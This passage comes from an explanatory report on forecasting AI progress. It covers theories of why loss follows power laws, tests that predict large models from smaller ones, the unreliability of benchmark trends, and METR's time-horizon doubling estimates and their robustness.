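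This support is weaker than it looks. The loss exponent is the slope's magnitude minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured one. Given the uncertainty, the implied exponent could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44.

The skills account also predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always lower than the parameter exponent α. But Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives a data exponent of 0.366, higher than its parameter exponent of 0.348, from which the account would predict 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the account predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

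### Crowded representations

A network has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and still more concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It does this by superposition, giving them directions that overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that these overlaps cause much of the loss. When many directions share a network of width m, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss from overlap should therefore be inversely proportional to m for a wide range of word frequencies.

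Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width in four families of open models, where the theory predicts 1. They inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. These results are fairly close for a theory based on a toy model with no layers for processing text.

The theory also identifies a likely break in the trend, almost exactly where the published data end. The models in this and earlier scaling studies have up to about 70 billion parameters and grow partly by getting wider. Beyond that size, developers have mostly added layers, so Liu and colleagues expect losses from processing to become more important than losses from crowding.

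### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct derivation of the power law for language. It covers the case where data is the scarce resource and requires only two facts about a text.

1. Tokens further apart are less closely related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−b.
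2. A training text of D tokens is a sample, so chance alone produces false correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn only from real correlations larger than this, which limits it to looking back about D^(1/(2b)) tokens.
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as n^−g.
4. Putting the usable context from step 2 into step 3 gives a removable loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)).

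Cagnetta and colleagues measured b and g for separate collections of AI-written short stories and Wikipedia articles, and compared the results with the loss of models they trained.

| Text | b | g | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 on the 5 smallest datasets; 0.149 to 0.175 on 12 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 on 8 datasets |

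Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust anything to make the prediction fit, which makes this the best match between theory and measurement so far. The prediction doesn't come entirely from the text, because nobody can count every possible context. They instead estimated g from trained models, using only three points for WikiText. They also assume that a model quickly learns to make good use of whatever context it can exploit, which they expect to fail for shallow networks.

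The tests cover usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000. In WikiText, the rate at which correlations between tokens fall with distance changes at about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the rate at shorter distances. The theory therefore implies that the loss exponent should change once a model learns from longer contexts.

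### How much comes from the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, dispute the common idea that power laws in loss come from power laws in data. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points. The walks contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one, which fitted better than an exponential curve.

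They also trained models on increasingly simplified imitations of English. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the kind of text affects the parameter exponent, even if the power-law form doesn't depend on it. This is a bigger problem for the skills account, which depends on a power law in how often skills are useful, than for superposition, which doesn't.

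Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, suggests that the manifold and skills accounts may describe different kinds of data. Brill's model links neighbouring data points if the same function handles both. When there are few links, the data form many separate clusters, each like a skill. Once the links pass a threshold, one giant cluster dominates and behaves like a single manifold. The model has so far been tested only on simulated data, and it doesn't yet give a scaling exponent for language.

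### The loss that remains

In theory, the constant E, the floor that the loss approaches, is a property of the text, not of the model. Cagnetta and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty about the next token that remains even with unlimited preceding text.

The floor in a fit may be higher than the true minimum loss. If a researcher varies only the number of parameters, the loss levels off above that minimum because the data are limited. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore fit a separate floor for each amount of data. They also argue that the standard formula, with its single floor E, has little theoretical support and conflicts with results for some simple models.

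Even when a researcher varies both, E is hard to estimate because every observation lies above it. A slightly higher E with a slightly steeper curve fits almost equally well. The table shows two invented curves.

| Scale, relative to the smallest run | Loss with floor 1.5 and exponent 0.100 | Loss with floor 1.7 and exponent 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
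| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 million | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| 1 billion | 1.69 | 1.80 |

Over the first thousandfold increase in scale, the two curves differ by at most about half a percent. At a billion times the starting scale, the first curve has fallen below the second curve's floor.

Leaving the floor out is worse, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that this can understate an exponent by more than half. That also complicates the tests of theory. The language exponent of 0.076 comes from a formula without a floor. Refitting with a floor gives 0.348, which under the manifold account implies a d of about 11 instead of 53, even further from the measured 90 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues also read their measured exponents from straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor. Their results are good evidence about how fast loss falls at small scale, but not about where it flattens.

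### From a theory of loss to a forecast

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which Michaud co-wrote, is optimistic about the field. But its authors write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They think the decisive test of a theory is predicting exponents in advance. No theory yet does so reliably across realistic settings, although they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. They add that exponents may depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the data.

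Forecasting is difficult because several mechanisms produce the same curve but imply different endpoints. The curve might bend when networks reach the directions in which the data manifold is thin, when they stop getting wider, or when they start learning from distant context.

Theory supports expecting loss to keep falling smoothly for a given architecture and kind of data, as long as parameters and data grow together and loss is still well above its floor. A new architecture could change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues cite toy problems on which another type of network learns from data more efficiently than transformers, and suggest that undiscovered designs might do the same for language. The advantage of such a design would grow with scale, as it would for Forethought's hypothetical algorithm.

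None of these theories derives a model's abilities from its loss. Loss is averaged over all tokens, so a rare skill barely affects it. If a skill matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5, the average falls by 0.000005. In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues saw networks master each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several scales, so we can't tell from the average whether an ability will arrive suddenly or gradually. Liu and colleagues add that models with the same loss may differ in reasoning, or in how much they gain from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

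Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when a skill will appear if they could estimate how often it helps predict the training text. One can imagine doing this for arithmetic by counting the sums in the text. It is much harder to know what to count for running a research project, which takes months and in which much of the reasoning is never written down.

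## Controlled experiments: predicting larger models from smaller ones

Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing why the exponent has the value it does. They measure the loss of small models and extend the curve to a larger one. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a training recipe: the model design, the mixture of text, and rules for setting quantities such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) at every size.
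2. Train many small models with that recipe, over a range of compute.
3. Fit a curve to their losses and record its prediction for a much larger model.
4. Train the larger model and compare.

Predicting a larger model's results from smaller models is the cleanest out-of-sample test in AI forecasting, because the forecaster commits to a number before the outcome exists and, ideally, the models differ only in scale. Developers also have a practical reason to run such tests, since tuning a very large model by trial and error is too expensive.

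### Two rules for dividing compute

In 2020, two years before Hoffmann and colleagues, Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide compute between model size and text. Kaplan's group estimated that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's group estimated C^0.50. With 100 times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's rule would be 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, model size and text would each increase tenfold.

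In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left out the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), which make up a large share of the parameters in the small models it studied. Suppose a model with 50 million parameters has 25 million in its embeddings, and a model with 1 billion has 100 million. The full count grows 20-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 36-fold, so leaving them out exaggerates the exponent. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study using Kaplan's counting method and small scale, they got results close to Kaplan's.

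*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also describes an explanation by Porian and colleagues, who resolved the discrepancy by correcting for three differences: the computation used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) for each model size. The two explanations overlap, since the last layer, like the embeddings, has an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

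The difference matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data. At a million times the compute, the optimal model sizes under the two rules differ by a factor of 24.

### What the refit changed

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two gave similar answers, but the third, which fitted the full formula for loss, did not. At Chinchilla's size it implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on about 20. Its estimate of the exponent for model size, between 0.454 and 0.455, was also implausibly precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take over 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

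The refit moved the exponent to 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the ratio to about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later varied the original analysis in several ways and also found that the original recommendations remained valid.

The refit therefore supported the advice on dividing compute, but it changed the formula's predicted loss for large models. The table applies both sets of constants to models with 20 training tokens per parameter.

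| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |

The two formulas agree almost exactly for the 1-billion-parameter model, which is well inside the range of the experiments. For the trillion-parameter model, which is far outside that range, the original formula predicts a loss below 1.817, the refit's floor. If the refit is right, no amount of compute could achieve that loss.

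The gap of 0.083 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The original formula predicts that reaching a loss of 1.878 takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the refit predicts. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two formulas, which describe the same set of experiments, differ by about two and a half years on when that loss is reached.

### Forecasts made before the result

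OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the floor on loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. The published graph shows a close match. But OpenAI gave no figure for the error and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't check the result.

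Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has made a forecast that outsiders can check. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in its Delphi series, which was trained with a single recipe, Marin registered the forecast in advance for the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Small errors in loss matter because, on the refitted Hoffmann curve, a 0.2% error at that scale is equivalent to an error of about 11% in compute, and a 1% error to about 70%.

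The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle physics data, covering 136 combinations of compute and model size. It then predicted the loss of five later models, trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

A bigger Marin run has been harder to predict. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) followed a model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. Marin's official scaling law for this model extrapolates from four smaller runs. Li and Liu compared it with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting from tabular data, on 14 measurements from the first 15% of training.

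| Forecast | Evidence used | Average error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's official scaling law | Four smaller runs | 0.058 |
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs | 0.079 |
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large run | 0.022 |

With the same evidence, the more flexible method did worse than the simple formula. It did better only after seeing the start of the run it was predicting, and nobody forecasting the systems of 2035 has such data. The comparison also measured errors in predicting intermediate losses, so it doesn't show how well either method predicts the finished model.

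The choice of curve can matter even for short extrapolations. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the loss of larger ones with up to 12 billion. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model. Adding a floor reduced the average error from 22% to 6% for models trained on the standard text, and from 22% to 10% for those trained on a version without duplicates.

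Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits diverge widely on four datasets, including the Delphi runs. So Delphi's accurate forecast doesn't show that its small runs allowed only one reasonable curve. The choice of formula and fitting method must have helped, and perhaps luck did too. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which covers a later stage of training, shows that such fits can be fragile, since removing the largest of the small runs makes the predictions worse and removing more makes the fit collapse.

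Developers also have to work to make loss predictable. OpenAI designed its training methods to behave the same way at different scales, and Delphi's recipe includes a rule for adjusting the learning rate as runs get longer. Without the right adjustments, a large model may not train as its smaller versions did. When Marin used a recipe from an 8-billion-parameter model to train a 32-billion-parameter one, the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the recipe during the run. The successful forecasts are therefore good evidence about carefully managed scaling but weaker evidence about scaling done in a hurry or with an unfamiliar design.

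### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

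OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts at a problem that succeed) rather than the share of problems solved. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method can't cover problems that the small models never solve. Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on such problems.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) studied a wider range of tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysing 46 from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a simple formula based on loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

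Seemingly minor choices could reverse a result. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on CoQA, which involves answering questions in conversation. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models reached good scores at a higher loss. Trends could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another group's, which used different models and a different question format.

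The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and may not hold in others. A trend can be hidden if the models cover too narrow a range of loss, as Lourie and colleagues found for one benchmark. Scores that jump may also follow an S-curve, which is regular but hard to fit from its flat early part. An average over many tasks may be smoother, but it can hide a failure on the task a forecast depends on, so forecasters need to test the relation for that task before extrapolating it.

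### Whether abrupt gains are real

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, where models below a certain size score close to chance on a task and larger ones do much better. If such jumps are common, experiments on small models can miss much of what larger models will do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the appearance of a jump.

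Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Similarly, the Delphi models' benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, while the probabilities the models assign to correct answers rise smoothly. Marin therefore predicts these probabilities from compute, then converts them into benchmark scores with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models.

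*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty, with multiple-choice tests, to the probability a model gives to the wrong answers. For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 20% while that of one wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%, the model goes from choosing correctly to choosing incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how every option's probability will change, and the average loss doesn't contain that information.

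Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent". Trends can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

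Schaeffer's explanation is probably right for many benchmarks, and it gives forecasters something better to measure. The jump still matters, though, because a program that is 95% correct may not run. To use the smooth quantity, forecasters also have to know what level of it corresponds to success. Marin can estimate that level for familiar benchmarks from models that already do well on them. This method doesn't work for tasks that no model can yet do.

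### Curves that can bend

If scores don't follow a simple curve, a more flexible one might help. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly together. With a single break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the scale, and a is the limit that y approaches. Well below the break at d, the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c. Well above it, the exponent is c + g. The parameter f controls how gradual the change is. If g is negative and large enough, the curve reverses direction, so the formula can also describe performance that gets worse before it gets better.

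Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on data held out at larger scales. It extrapolated best on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while none of the others was best on more than 14% of either. In one bird recognition test, its error was about 1.2%, compared with 2.7% for the next best formula and 6.9% for a plain power law.

The formula helps once a break has begun to show in the data, but it can't predict one before then. When x is far below d, the factor in the second bracket is almost exactly 1 whatever d and g are, so the observations contain almost no information about either.

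A Bayesian method can at least estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on artificial scaling curves. Some fell steadily, some changed slope up to three times, and some fell, rose and fell again. Given the start of a real curve, the network returns a range of possible continuations with probabilities. Lee and colleagues found that the network made better predictions and gave better estimates of uncertainty than existing methods on a variety of real curves.

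However, they never let an artificial curve break after the last observation if it was falling at that point. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the predictions too vague to be useful. This is sensible for planning the next training run, but for a forecast over many orders of magnitude, the stated uncertainty leaves out the possibility of an unforeseen break.

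Hu and colleagues used a neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a formula. It learned from 9,504 records of how models' test scores had changed during training. Given the first 20% of a new training run, it predicted the scores for the rest. Its average error over all 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. The next table gives averages over ten well-known benchmarks for a wider set of methods.

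| Method | Information about the new run | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average training score | None | 5.5 |
| S-curve | True future loss | 3.6 |
| Broken power law | True future loss | 3.5 |
| LC-PFN, a general Bayesian model of learning curves | Scores from the first 20% | 3.1 |
| Hu's network without loss data | Scores from the first 20% | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu | Scores from the first 20%, and the probabilities of individual tokens | 1.8 |

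The broken power law barely improved on the S-curve in this test, despite its good record on Caballero's data. NeuNeu did best. The version without loss data did nearly as well, so most of NeuNeu's advantage came from learning how scores usually develop and seeing the start of the run. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also good, with ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes containing 77.6%.

However, predicting the rest of a run from its first fifth extrapolates by only a factor of five, far less than forecasts of transformative AI require. Li and Liu come closer to the original design by using only smaller models to predict the scores of larger ones. Their average error on a ten-task score was 1.6 percentage points, but the larger models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the method underestimated the scores of the best ones.

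### When the recipe changes

All these tests are clean because they hold the training recipe roughly constant. Over several years, however, developers change recipes. Caballero and colleagues note that the methods that work best at small scale are often no longer the best at larger scale, so scaling gives developers a reason to switch.

A new training recipe can make an old scaling curve badly out of date. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, fits a scaling law to the company's current recipe and compares it with four leading open models. The recipe needed 15 to 127 times less compute to reach the same loss on a set of maths problems. If compute grows fivefold a year, that saving equals 1.7 to 3 years of growth. The saving may be smaller on other kinds of text, particularly if Magic's training data contain a lot of maths.

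Changing the training recipe can also remove an apparent limit. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied what happens when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. With standard settings, adding parameters or repeating the text eventually leads to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. When they increased weight decay, which keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual strength, the loss fell steadily as models grew, following a power law. Someone extrapolating from the standard recipe might have concluded that larger models were useless without more text, even though the settings were part of the problem.

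Reinforcement learning is a bigger change because it can greatly improve what a model does, yet the forecast of the model's loss doesn't include it. In 2023, OpenAI found that its reinforcement learning from human feedback had no significant effect on GPT-4's exam scores, which seemed to come mainly from learning to predict text. Training that rewards correct answers can have a much larger effect. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes such training on the largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had predicted to within 0.2%. Over 160 steps, the model's average reward on hard competition maths rose from about 4% to about 29%. The reward comes from the training problems, so it may overstate the improvement on new ones. Even so, two copies of a model with the same predicted loss could differ about sevenfold in average reward on these problems, depending on how developers trained them afterwards.

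The standard formula also omits inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A model that solves a problem in 4% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a research proposal. A forecaster who plots scores against training compute alone would miss this gain or mistake it for an effect of training.

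Developers can repeat the experiment by training small models with the new recipe, or by varying the amount of reinforcement learning, and fitting a new curve. The new curve lets them predict the next model, but it holds only until the next major change.

One can also argue that old curves are still useful as conservative forecasts when recipes change. Developers can always go back to an old recipe, so its curve shows roughly the least that a given amount of compute can achieve, as long as they have enough suitable text. This argument is good for loss but weaker for test scores, which don't always improve when loss does. It also doesn't show how much better a new recipe might be, which a government needs to estimate if it wants to know how soon transformative AI could arrive.

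Small models can't show how a future training recipe will scale, because nobody can train them with a recipe that doesn't exist yet. The main evidence about future recipes is how much past ones improved results. Trends in capability by release date include those improvements, but don't separate them from the effects of growth in compute.

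## Time series: measured AI capability plotted against release date

The best-known plot of AI capability against release date is METR's chart of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

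### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method, which has five steps:

1. Time people on tasks. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out a script from four file names (3 seconds), and one of the longer ones is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades (8 hours). Skilled contractors attempted most of them against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
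2. Run the AI on the same tasks. Each model made about eight attempts at each task, and software scored the results. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. Plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

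The curve in step 3 is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, the fitted curve gives it an 80% chance of success on 24-minute tasks. The curve has two parameters and is symmetrical around its midpoint, so it must also give the model a 20% chance on ten-hour tasks. METR noted in January 2026 that, as a result, getting better at very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

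A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still reliably solve some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long a capable newcomer would take. On a sample of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

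In the original data, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. They doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a sample of tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope.

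### How the doubling time changed

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software. The table compares its doubling times with those from the original method, which METR kept applying to new models during 2025.

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
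| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both versions of METR's task suite show time horizons growing faster in recent years. For models released since 2023, the new version shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Extrapolated over three years, the shorter doubling time gives a time horizon about 3.3 times as long.

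METR extended the tasks again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, and reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time falls between the last two figures for Time Horizon 1.1, so the faster growth seems to have continued.

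Only part of this record is an out-of-sample test. Time Horizon 1.1 kept 155 of the original tasks, and most of the models it covered already had estimates. Its results show that the measurement is fairly repeatable, but they provide little evidence about whether the trend can predict anything.

Models released after the first paper are a better test. o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. Ten months later, the horizon would be 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 11.3 hours if it doubled every four. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That estimate is closer to the faster trend, but its confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours barely includes the slower one.

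The November tasks are the strongest test so far, because they are longer than the old ones and many of the models are new. Horizons kept growing on the longer tasks, which suggests that the trend didn't depend on something peculiar to the older ones. But METR chose the new tasks after it knew the trend, and many of the task lengths are estimates. A doubling time fitted to the new results is also weaker evidence than a prediction registered in advance, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4's loss. And the continued growth is in tasks with checkable answers, since models did much worse on tasks requiring judgement.

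### Why 16 hours was the limit

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The older set was running out of tasks that the best models usually failed.

METR had noted in February that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By one count, 19 tasks would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. When a model fails only a few tasks, those failures largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If it crosses beyond the longest tasks,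 the crossing point is an extrapolation.

The interval for Opus 4.6 was therefore very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the 12-hour figure literally because ability levels in that range were so hard to tell apart.

Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so it changed the trend's slope as well as its level.

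### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, but it may be an average of a few attempts by people of different ability, or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how much the resulting errors matter.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
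| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

Many errors have little effect on the estimated doubling time because they change the measured length of every task by about the same factor. If everyone METR hired had taken twice as long, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Forecasters can usually tolerate this kind of error. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it moves a predicted date by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or eight months if they double every seven.

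An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the hardest tasks look too short. If the correct time for each task were proportional to the recorded time raised to the power 1.1, horizons would grow 10% faster on a logarithmic scale, and a seven-month doubling time would fall to 6.4 months.

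Results from another benchmark suggest that the effect could be much larger. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. They suggest that the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench tasks take may have underestimated the times for easier tasks by more than those for harder ones, which would exaggerate the growth.

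The doubling time also depends on what counts as success. METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, so a 50% success rate is close to theirs. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task at which the AI is at least as reliable as people. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The two figures describe different quantities, so they don't conflict. There is a reason to prefer the human-relative measure for predicting when AI will match contractors, but higher success rates matter more to someone who needs work done reliably.

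### What a doubling means

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes should be as hard for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that converts human time into difficulty. In their simpler version,

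log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

where p is the chance of success and α is the AI's ability. The curve f can rise quickly or slowly but never fall, and it is the same for every AI. They also fitted a more elaborate version that gives each task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of the same length can differ. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one, and a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement.

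This may explain part of the apparent acceleration. In METR's data, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than a year later, had one of about an hour. Models crossed most of the flat stretch between those two releases, so a trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 may overstate how fast ability improved. This effect can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, and METR's method doesn't build in that growth, because it doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons.

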